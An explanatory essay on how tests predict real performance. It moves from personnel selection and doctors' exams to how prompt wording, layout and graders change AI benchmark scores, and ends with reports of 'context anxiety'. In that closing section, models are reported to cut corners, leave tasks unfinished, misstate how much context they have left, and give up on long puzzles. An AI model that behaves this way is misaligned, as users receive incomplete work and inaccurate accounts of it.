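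Sackett and colleagues argued that this overcorrects, often by a lot, because the employees in a concurrent study were hired by some method other than the new test. Suppose the employer hired the better half of applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the new test. The standard deviation of scores on the new test will be only about 8% smaller among employees than among applicants, so there is little to correct. Sackett and colleagues found that the narrowing becomes serious when the old method correlates above about 0.7 with the new test and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They advised against correcting unless researchers have good evidence of how much the range of scores has narrowed.

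Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Ones and Viswesvaran disputed the same premise. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answered that their position follows from the standard formulas. They accept that restriction can be large in a concurrent study but consider it implausible that it is large on average. The two sides disagree mainly about how employers chose the people in old studies, which many of those studies did not record.

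Most of the argument concerns tests of mental ability, whose estimated validity fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the new approach. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh, Ones, Viswesvaran and colleagues, 2025) continues the argument.

The dispute leaves some doubt about whether 0.33 is too low for work samples. Only one of the coefficients that Roth and colleagues collected came from job applicants, and the researchers had too little information to correct for range restriction. Employers also dismiss people who cannot do the work, who would have done worst on a work sample. That could narrow the range of scores even if nobody used the test for hiring. The true figure among applicants may well be higher, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

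### What the coefficients mean for an employer

A correlation is easier to judge as a probability. If test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, we can write job performance as r times the test score plus √(1 − r²) times everything else that affects it, all in standard units. If we plot each person's test score on one axis and "everything else" on the other, the normal model makes the points equally dense in every direction from the centre. People in the top half on the test fill half of the plane, and people in the top half on the job fill another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The formula gives the share of the first half that the second one overlaps.

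| Correlation | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the top half on the job | Average job performance of top-half scorers, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 50% | 0 |
| 0.26 (work samples, uncorrected) | 58% | 0.21 |
| 0.33 (work samples, current estimate) | 61% | 0.26 |
| 0.54 (work samples, old estimate) | 68% | 0.43 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 100% | 0.80 |

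About four in ten of the people who score above average on a work sample will perform below average on the job, if the correlation between the two is 0.33, as currently estimated. The test is still worth using. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation of the yearly value of an employee's output at 40% of salary or more, which is $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. The top half of test-takers score 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on average, so hiring from that half instead of at random would gain 0.33 × 0.80 × $16,000, or about $4,200 per employee per year, before the cost of the test. The old estimate of the correlation would give about $6,900.

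Work samples also suit only some vacancies. They are expensive to build, and an applicant who has never learned the trade cannot take one.

Like any correlation, these coefficients cannot show whether a work sample makes everyone look better than they are at work. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same people on the same task when they are being tested and when they are not.

### Typical and maximum performance

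In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of what a person can do from tests of what a person usually does. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work in 1988, as Klehe and Latham recount in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008). *Maximum performance* is what people do when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only for a short time. *Typical performance* is what they do over a long period when nobody has told them to make a special effort and they are hardly aware of being measured. Most real situations fall between the two.

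Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared typical and maximum performance in two samples of supermarket cashiers, of 635 and 735 people. They measured typical performance by the speed and accuracy of the cashiers' ordinary work at the till. To measure maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to do their best and timed them on a standard load of groceries. The two measures were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary shift. Erratic work at the till cannot be the main reason for this weak relationship, because cashiers' speeds in one week correlated about 0.80 with their speeds in another.

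The theory is that people perform differently on a test than on the job because performance depends on both ability and motivation. Almost everyone works harder during a short, watched test, so the remaining differences between people come mostly from ability. On an ordinary workday, people also differ in how hard they work. An employer who hires based on a short test may therefore get people who can work quickly but seldom do.

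This may also partly explain why Inskeep's sewing tests failed. They timed operators briefly, while piece-rate earnings build up over many working days. But nobody has tested that explanation, and the earnings themselves may have been a poor measure of skill.

### What changes when someone watches

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They asked students to imagine working for a computer retailer and to look up competitors' prices in two online catalogues. The work was easy to learn but tedious, because many products had almost identical names and the search function did not work. Each student worked alone in a room for 90 minutes, at a computer with games and open internet access, while software recorded everything they did. Halfway through, the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left. If asked, the experimenter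 said they were "just checking how you're doing".

The results cover 138 students. Eight more had walked out, most of them because they found the work too boring or too strenuous.

| | Before the visit | While watched | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
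| Search-strategy score (higher is better) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students found about 30% more prices per minute while the experimenter watched, mainly because they worked harder. But they were slightly less likely than they were afterwards to use efficient search methods, such as looking up the same product at both shops or staying on the same catalogue page for the next similar product. Klehe and Anderson suggest that the experimenter may have distracted them or made some of them anxious. So a watcher can raise effort and impair thinking at the same time, and which effect is larger will depend on the task. Effort mattered more in the dull search for prices, but in the whiteboard programming experiment described earlier, the watched students did much worse.

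As the theory predicts, ability mattered more during the five watched minutes. The correlation between a short knowledge test and performance was 0.33 before those minutes, 0.50 during them and 0.25 after. The correlation between time on task and performance fell from 0.59 to 0.41 under observation, then rose to 0.55. Effort still made a difference while people were being watched, so even a watched test does not measure ability alone.

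Students' rankings changed too. Their performance before the visit correlated 0.73 with their performance after it, but their performance during the visit correlated only 0.49 with their later performance, even though the two were closer in time. The correlation may be lower partly because five minutes is a small sample of someone's work.

An afternoon in a laboratory is a poor substitute for years in a job, and other studies have given mixed results. Klehe and Latham cite another laboratory experiment in which people did no better under maximum conditions than under typical ones. In their own study, classmates rated 167 business students on teamwork, once for the whole term and once for five days of maximum performance. Ability predicted both ratings, but motivation predicted only the rating for the term. They also quote Sackett's complaint that few studies compare the two kinds of performance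 fairly, with the same measure, at the same level of detail and at the same point in time.

Beus and Whitman (2012) combined the available studies and estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42, after correcting for measurement error. By the formula above, someone who performs in the top half while being measured has about a 64% chance of doing so day to day. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting of the study, so 0.42 is a rough guide for any one job. At that correlation, even a perfect measure of maximum performance would predict ordinary work only moderately well.

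The distinction between typical and maximum performance also raises a problem for validity coefficients. A supervisor who checks on an employee creates much the same situation as the experimenter did. Among the supermarket cashiers, supervisors' ratings tracked maximum performance more closely than typical performance. If this is common, a work sample could predict ratings well because both show people at their best, and its coefficient would overstate how well it predicts everyday work. Meta-analysis gives this worry little support so far. Roth and colleagues found that work samples correlated almost equally with supervisors' ratings and with objective measures of performance. But objective measures can also show people at their best if they come from a short period when employees know their output is being counted.

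### Doctors in an examination and in their own surgeries

The most realistic comparison comes from medicine. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, compared family doctors in the Netherlands under both conditions. They trained healthy people to play patients with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes needing a check-up. These "standardised patients" visited the doctors during normal surgery hours and afterwards recorded what each doctor had asked, examined and advised. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier but did not know when they would happen, and they detected none of the standardised patients.

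Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school for an examination. They saw the same four cases, played by different people, in rooms fitted out like their own. The researchers told them to do their best and to take as long as they needed, and recorded the consultations on video.

| Across all four cases | Own surgery | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions taken (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
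| Superfluous actions taken | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions taken | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Total time | 39 minutes | 56 minutes |

In the examination, the doctors took 72% of the actions that national standards required, compared with 55% in their own surgeries. The examination therefore overestimated their daily performance by 17 percentage points. Even the 55% may be slightly too high, since the doctors knew that any new patient might be an actor.

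The examination also made the doctors less efficient. They took more than twice as many superfluous actions, and required actions fell from about 68% of the total to 60%. Part of the difference must come from time, because a doctor with a full waiting room cannot spend 17 minutes on a headache, the average in the examination. Extra effort and extra time probably both helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

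Doctors who took more actions in the examination did not tend to take more in the surgery either (the correlation was −0.04). With only 34 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.30. Four cases are also too few to measure a doctor well, which lowers any correlation. The examination and the surgery matched particularly poorly on the diabetes case, perhaps because doctors normally spread the care of a chronic disease over several visits. Without that case, the correlation was 0.29.

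Rethans and colleagues found a higher correlation between examination and practice, 0.45, when they divided the share of a doctor's actions that were required by the length of the consultation. They concluded that an examination can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account. But consultation time alone correlated 0.49 between the two settings, while the share of required actions had almost no correlation. The combined score may therefore show little more than that doctors who are quick in the examination are also quick in practice.

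The examination overstated the number of required actions that these doctors took in their daily work by about a third. Lack of realism can hardly explain this gap, because the examination used the same complaints, equally well-trained patients and the same scoring standards as the surgery visits. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, since only 31% of the invited doctors agreed to take part, and the researchers chose those who worked near the university.

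## How the wording and layout of a prompt change an AI model's score

The Dutch doctors faced the same complaints in two settings, but the actors and the day differed. Someone testing a language model can hold everything constant except the look of the text. These two columns ask the same question:

| Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|
| Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? | QUESTION – Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
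| Options: (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars | OPTIONS – [I] Venus [II] Mercury [III] Mars |
| Answer: | ANSWER – |

If two versions of a question differ only in their capitals and brackets, anyone who can answer one can answer the other. But a language model receives each version as a different list of tokens, so it may answer them differently unless it has learned in training that these differences don't matter here.

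Researchers agree that changing the layout or wording of a prompt changes a model's score, but they disagree about how much of this change comes from the model and how much from the software that marks its answers.

### The search for the best and worst layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent prompt layouts and estimates how far apart a model's scores on them can be. It uses a grammar, a set of rules for building prompts out of fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The program can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitals in the labels and the numbering of the options, but not the words, so all the layouts for a task mean the same thing.

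The *spread* is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Running every layout on every question would take a lot of computation, so FormatSpread uses a method for finding the best-paying slot machine without playing each one for hours. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each layout. In each round, it draws a random value from every range, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and narrows that layout's range. Promising layouts get most of the questions. It uses half its allotted tests to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst.

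Sclar and colleagues tested several 2023 models on 53 tasks, using ten random prompt layouts for each task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Gaps were still large for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

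The 76-point spread became the best-known number in this field, but it is the most extreme of many results. Even the median spread, 7.5 points, compares the best layout with the worst. If the scores of ten layouts follow a bell curve, the best and worst are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so a 7.5-point spread implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A tester who picked one layout at random would then get a score within 2.4 points of the model's average about two-thirds of the time.

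Prompt layout can change which model scores higher when two models are close. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with the much larger LLaMA-2-70B in cases where one beat the other by at least two points in one layout. In another layout, the loser won by at least two points 14% of the time. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit the other, so they recommended reporting a range of scores over many layouts.

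### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the words as well as the layout, and tested newer models. They took eight existing benchmarks and altered the prompts in four ways:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing small words such as "the", extra spaces, and words that run together or split in two.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
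- Added context: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording, with GPT-4o as the writer.

GPT-5 inspected 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes to check that the altered questions still had the same answers. It found five that had lost something essential, and human experts who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed with its judgments.

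The table gives results for the six multiple-choice benchmarks, which include MMLU (questions from dozens of school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each drop is how many percentage points the score fell under the most harmful change of its kind.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
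| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damage to individual words lowered every model's score, including those of the two commercial models at the top. Paraphrases hardly changed the scores, except for GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may have had little effect because GPT-4o, which wrote them, produces tidy, standard prose that other models process easily.

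The word-level column overstates the drop that most users' typing would cause. It reports the worst result from six changes, while the other columns report the worst from three. The default settings also give each word a 50% chance of a typo, and most people misspell far fewer words than that. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points with these typos. Milder changes often did little or no harm. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points, and padding the prompt with spaces raised it by 1.5.

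Ten of the changes, as different as splitting words and adding a persona, each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Something common to those runs may have lowered all ten scores, or the original run may have scored high by chance, since ten separate weaknesses of nearly the same size seem unlikely. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that many testers use to save computing costs, so these drops are a poor guide to how it behaves when it can reason for longer.

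The largest drop in the table came from putting quotation marks at each end of the prompt, which halved Llama 3.1 8B's score to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the score with quotation marks was 10.7%, well below chance. A model that had only lost track of the question would guess, and so score near chance. The grader accepted only a letter inside a particular pair of tags, so it is more likely that the model stopped using the tags.

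On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes to the prompts lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the damaged words into its programs, and a program containing "return numbe r" does not run, even if its logic is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, adding context to the prompts raised the same model's score by nearly 12 points.

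A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (Qwen and Llama) in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in ranking, even a swap between two neighbouring models. One such swap would still leave a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the rankings are identical. In prompts without worked examples, the average correlation ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks, so some changes reordered the models substantially.

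### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt, and how much from some questions simply being harder than others. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' accuracies + average of a(1 − a)

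An item is a question, and a is the share of its prompt versions that the model gets right. If the model gets every version right or every version wrong, a(1 − a) is zero, so the item adds nothing to the second part. If it gets half of them right, a(1 − a) is 0.25, the largest possible value.

Here are four items:

| Item | Accuracy across prompts (a) | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
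| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.0625 |

The model gets 62.5% of all answers right, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Prompt sensitivity accounts for 0.0625 of that, or 27%, and item difficulty accounts for the remaining 0.172. By this measure, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

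These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt only once. If the model were unsure about item 3 and got it right half the time even with an identical prompt, the formula would still attribute the whole 0.0625 to the prompt. Separating the effect of the prompt changes from the model's own randomness would take repeated runs of each version. The shares also apply only to the particular changes tested, since harsher typos would raise them.

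Prompt sensitivity can also make up a large share of the variance when scores change little. For example, a model might always answer 96 questions out of 100 correctly and get the other four right in half of their versions. Its average would be 98%, and its score could never fall below 96%. Yet prompt sensitivity would make up 51% of its variance, because there is so little other variance. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, on which many models now do so well that sensitivity to wording accounts for much of the remaining difference between them.

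### Synonyms and separators

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of vocabulary and grammar on benchmark scores. The researchers used a language model to replace words with synonyms in one version of each benchmark and to change sentence structure in another (for instance, from active to passive). Across the 23 models they tested, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and new sentence structures lowered it by 1.6.

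Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammar, but one of their examples suggests another explanation. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more than others for survival. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs" in the original and "Ladder of necessities" in the synonym version. Because the new wording replaces the name of Maslow's theory, a psychology student who had learned it might hesitate too. They instructed the language model to keep technical terms, but here it did not. Some of the 7.7 points may therefore come from damaged questions. That would also help explain why paraphrases did so little harm in *Brittlebench*, where GPT-4o reworded the question.

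Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that size does not make a model robust. However, the smallest models' scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost only 0.9 points.

Synonyms hardly changed the MMLU ranking. The rank agreement (Kendall's τ of 0.98) suggests that they reversed the order in only two or three of the 253 pairs formed by the 23 models. This is close to the uniform shift described earlier, because the scores fell but a buyer would have picked the same model. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, new sentence structures reversed about 16 pairs.

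Layout can have much larger effects when the prompt contains worked examples, because the model has to tell where one example ends and the next begins. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between examples, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The gap between the MMLU scores with the best and worst characters was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, they could rank any of the three models first.

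GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 46 points. But only the question mark and the colon brought it below 60%, and without them the gap would be 18 points. Su and colleagues also had to replace the software that extracted GPT-4o's answers because the original could not read them, and the replacement may have missed some too.

There is good evidence that the separator, the character placed between examples in a prompt, also affects the models themselves. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of its attention to the right entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. Telling models which character separated the examples also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%. That makes sense, since a question mark is an unusual way to mark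 the end of an example and the prompt had not explained it.

Even with the best separator, some models may have scored below their ability. Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 52.0% on MMLU in these tests, but Kostić and colleagues measured 62.8% without giving the model any examples.

### Correct answers that the grader misses

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that grading methods cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Many benchmarks use one of two simple methods. Some compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having it write an answer. A model that would have written "The answer is B" will give the letter B a low probability as its first word, so the comparison may come out wrong. Other benchmarks have the model write an answer and then search the text for a fixed pattern, which misses a correct answer in an unexpected form. With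 either method, a new prompt layout can change how the model phrases its answer and lower the score even though the answer is the same.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They graded the answers by the usual methods and again with a language model as judge, which was given the question and the correct answer and decided whether each response matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under the usual grading, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that grading and half a point with the judge.

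The rankings also became steadier. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92. On MATH, where the ordinary grader can match equal expressions written differently, the correlation was already 0.96 and the language-model judge made almost no difference. So a grader does not have to be a language model, as long as it accepts a correct answer in more than one form.

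The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for GPQA with the judge, but that figure includes three commercial models. Adding stronger models makes a ranking look more stable because they stay on top whichever template is used.

They also had people check a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong. On GPQA the figure was 52%, so at least one template changed the verdict on nearly half the questions. The check confirms that the judge graded well, but it also shows that a model's answers to hard questions depend more on the template than the average score suggests.

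Other work confirms that grading software can be badly wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that, in cybersecurity benchmarks, the same outputs from one model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when they had to match the right answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. In another benchmark, the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the grading software accepted the last suitable string anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30% of the responses in which at least one of them yielded an answer.

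These failures affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching grader could not find an answer. On ARC-Challenge, the rate was 0% for Gemma-3-27B and 98% for the smallest EuroLLM model. On GPQA, it was 4% for Gemma-3-27B and 25% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A benchmark that uses such a grader ranks models partly by how well they follow the answer format it expects.

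### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Settling the dispute requires measuring accuracy separately from readability, the share of answers that the grading software can read. Mehta (2026) did this for four models from 2024 in *Format Sensitivity Index*. He put the same questions from seven benchmarks into five formats, including one that asked for the bare answer, one for labelled fields, and one for JSON, a structured notation that programs can read. For each model, the Format Sensitivity Index is the gap in accuracy between its best and worst format, averaged over the benchmarks. A second index measures the same gap in readability.

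| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 0.3 |

A model's accuracy tends to fall when software can read fewer of its answers. In an extreme case, Phi-4 was asked for JSON and nothing else, but it usually began with the symbols that mark a block of computer code. The software could read only 2.8% of its answers, so its accuracy was 0.7%. Across all the results, after Mehta adjusted for differences between models, benchmarks and formats, a 10-point fall in the share of readable answers went with an 8-point fall in accuracy.

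This supports Hua and colleagues on layouts and output formats, though Mehta's setup probably exaggerates the problem. He cut off every response after 24 tokens, and in one format he asked the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, so some responses may have been unreadable because they stopped too early. Mehta also ran each prompt five times, and in 42% of cases the five answers were not all the same. A researcher who ran each prompt only once could mistake this chance variation for an effect of the prompt. Testers can reduce the variation by having the model always pick its most likely next token.

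Rewording a question can change a model's score even when the grader accepts different forms of the same answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the grader, so "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" all counted as the same answer. They generated about 20 rewordings of each problem and tested eight open-weight models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in both the original wording and every rewording.

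The 38.2% sounds worse than it is, because a problem counts as a failure if the model gets even one of about 20 attempts wrong. If each of 20 rewordings independently made the model miss only 4% of the problems it had solved, it would get just 44% of them right in all 20 versions. Some of the rewordings may also have been unfair. In one problem, the model must add up the thicknesses of four books. A rewording replaced some of the stated facts with questions, such as how much thinner the third book is than the second, and Phi-4 replied that it lacked information. That seems reasonable from the example as Thakur and colleagues print it, with some of the text left out. They used another language model to check that each rewording kept the same correct answer, but did not compare that model's judgments with people's.

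When other helper models served as writer, checker and judge, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong under at least one rewording fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. That share is still large, and failures to read a letter or a tag cannot explain it.

The two sides conflict less than they appear to. If a new layout mainly changes how the model presents its answer, most of the fall in its score probably comes from the grader. Rewording the question itself does change some answers. Su and colleagues' evidence on separators shows that layout can also disrupt the model directly, particularly when it hides where the worked examples begin and end.

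### What happens with newer models

Rewording a prompt usually changes a capable model's average score much less than its individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 38.3% to 37.4%, while about 14% of its answers changed. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant sentences turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the added sentences had no effect.

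In the same work, reordering the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting the premises, with the same logical content, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and that of GPT-5, the newer and stronger model, by a further 11.2.

Changing a prompt can still cause large failures. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The model was right on 53.9% of 154 clauses when the prompt included worked examples, and on 92.9% of the same clauses when it didn't. The low score came from the model's answers rather than a grading error. With the examples, GPT-5.4 answered yes for 98.7% of the clauses, when about half deserved it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% with the examples included, so a comparison that used only that prompt would have put GPT-5.4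 more than 30 points behind them, although it can clearly do the task. Removing examples is a bigger change than swapping brackets, but testers decide whether to include them as routinely as they choose a layout.

Wording also affects scores on tasks with no right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent alien creatures and scores how novel they are. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt, and its averages with five rewordings ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. It scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original prompt but lower with three of the five rewordings. Each average comes from only ten responses, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

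### Tidy tests and untidy users

Most benchmarks use one clean prompt per question, but users make typos, leave out words and paste in text with broken spacing. Romanou and colleagues therefore argue that clean benchmarks overestimate how models will perform in use. They are probably right, but the overestimate is likely to be small for a strong model with ordinary users. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2 points on MMLU from typos, even at those harsh default settings. Software generated those typos, so the experiment doesn't measure how much users' real mistakes would lower scores.

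Benchmarks can underestimate a model by much more than they overestimate it. If a benchmark's layout causes a model to make mistakes, or its grader cannot read the model's answers, the score may be tens of points too low for a user who can read the response and see that it is right. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult math problems, Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B solved 61.8% of the problems as originally worded and 93.6% in at least one wording. No user would try 20 versions of every question, and many could not tell which answer was correct. But a user who can check the answer and ask again will get more correct answers than a benchmark score based on one attempt would suggest.

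However, an unreadable answer is a failure if another program has to use it. Suppose a company connects Phi-4 to a billing system that accepts only bare JSON. If the model wraps its answers in code marks as often as it did in Mehta's test, the system will reject nearly all of them, and the accuracy of 0.7% will be a fair forecast. An engineer could fix this in an afternoon with software that strips the marks or forces the model to write valid JSON, and the score would then greatly underestimate how well the model performs in the billing system.

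## Whether language models do worse under pressure

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, its *context window*, covers the instructions, any files the model has read and everything it has written so far. In September 2025 the software company Cognition rebuilt its programming assistant, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, and noticed that the model hurried as the window filled up. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model summarised its work, made quicker decisions and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, giving very precise but wrong estimates. Cognition called this behaviour *context anxiety*.

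The name describes only behaviour, although it suggests a likeness to test anxiety. No test score can show whether a model feels anything. Testers need to know whether a model's performance changes for reasons other than the difficulty of the task.

### Running short of room

Cognition switched on a mode with a million-token context window but capped the model's use at 200,000 tokens, and the model stopped hurrying. Since it could never use the extra room, its estimate of how much room it had, more than the actual amount, seems to have caused the hurrying. This is good evidence, but it comes from one company's experience with one product.

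Anthropic reports that its engineers ran into the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary did not help enough, so they cleared the context window completely and gave a written handover to a fresh copy of the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the fix soon became unnecessary, because the behaviour was gone when the engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same software.

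If a model with context anxiety hurries as much in a test as it does in use, its score still accurately predicts how it will perform. A benchmark of short tasks never fills the context window, so it would overestimate a model that hurries on long jobs. A test would underestimate the model only if something about the test made the model hurry more than it does in use.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

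*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for context anxiety under controlled conditions. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must move all the others to the spare peg, then move them on top of it once it is in place. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Two disks take 3 moves and twelve take 4,095, but the method stays the same.

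Six models each had to write out every move for 30 puzzles of each size, from 2 to 12 disks (leaving out 9 and 11). Software errors reduced the total to 1,585 runs. Other language models, acting as judges, then read each model's reasoning and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up on the puzzle with such a remark, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the moves wrong.

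| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | 8-disk puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gave up in this way, but it solved the fewest 8-disk puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behavior gave rise to the term "context anxiety", was also among the models that expressed the least worry. Hurrying through a long programming session and declining to write out a long list may be different behaviors, even if both are called context anxiety.

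To estimate how much worry costs, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted a regression:

accuracy = baseline + β × worry + model effect + difficulty effect + error

"Worry" records whether the judges found worry in that run. The model effect is a constant for each model, and the difficulty effect is a constant for each number of disks. β is then the difference in accuracy between runs with and without worry, after adjusting for model and number of disks. The estimate was −0.153, meaning accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with worry, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. Among correct answers, those with worry used 54% more tokens.

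Igbinedion and colleagues think models worry because they misjudge how much text a solution needs. They asked each model how many tokens its answer had taken and compared this estimate with the true number. The models overestimated by about 24% in runs with worry and underestimated by 19% in runs without it.

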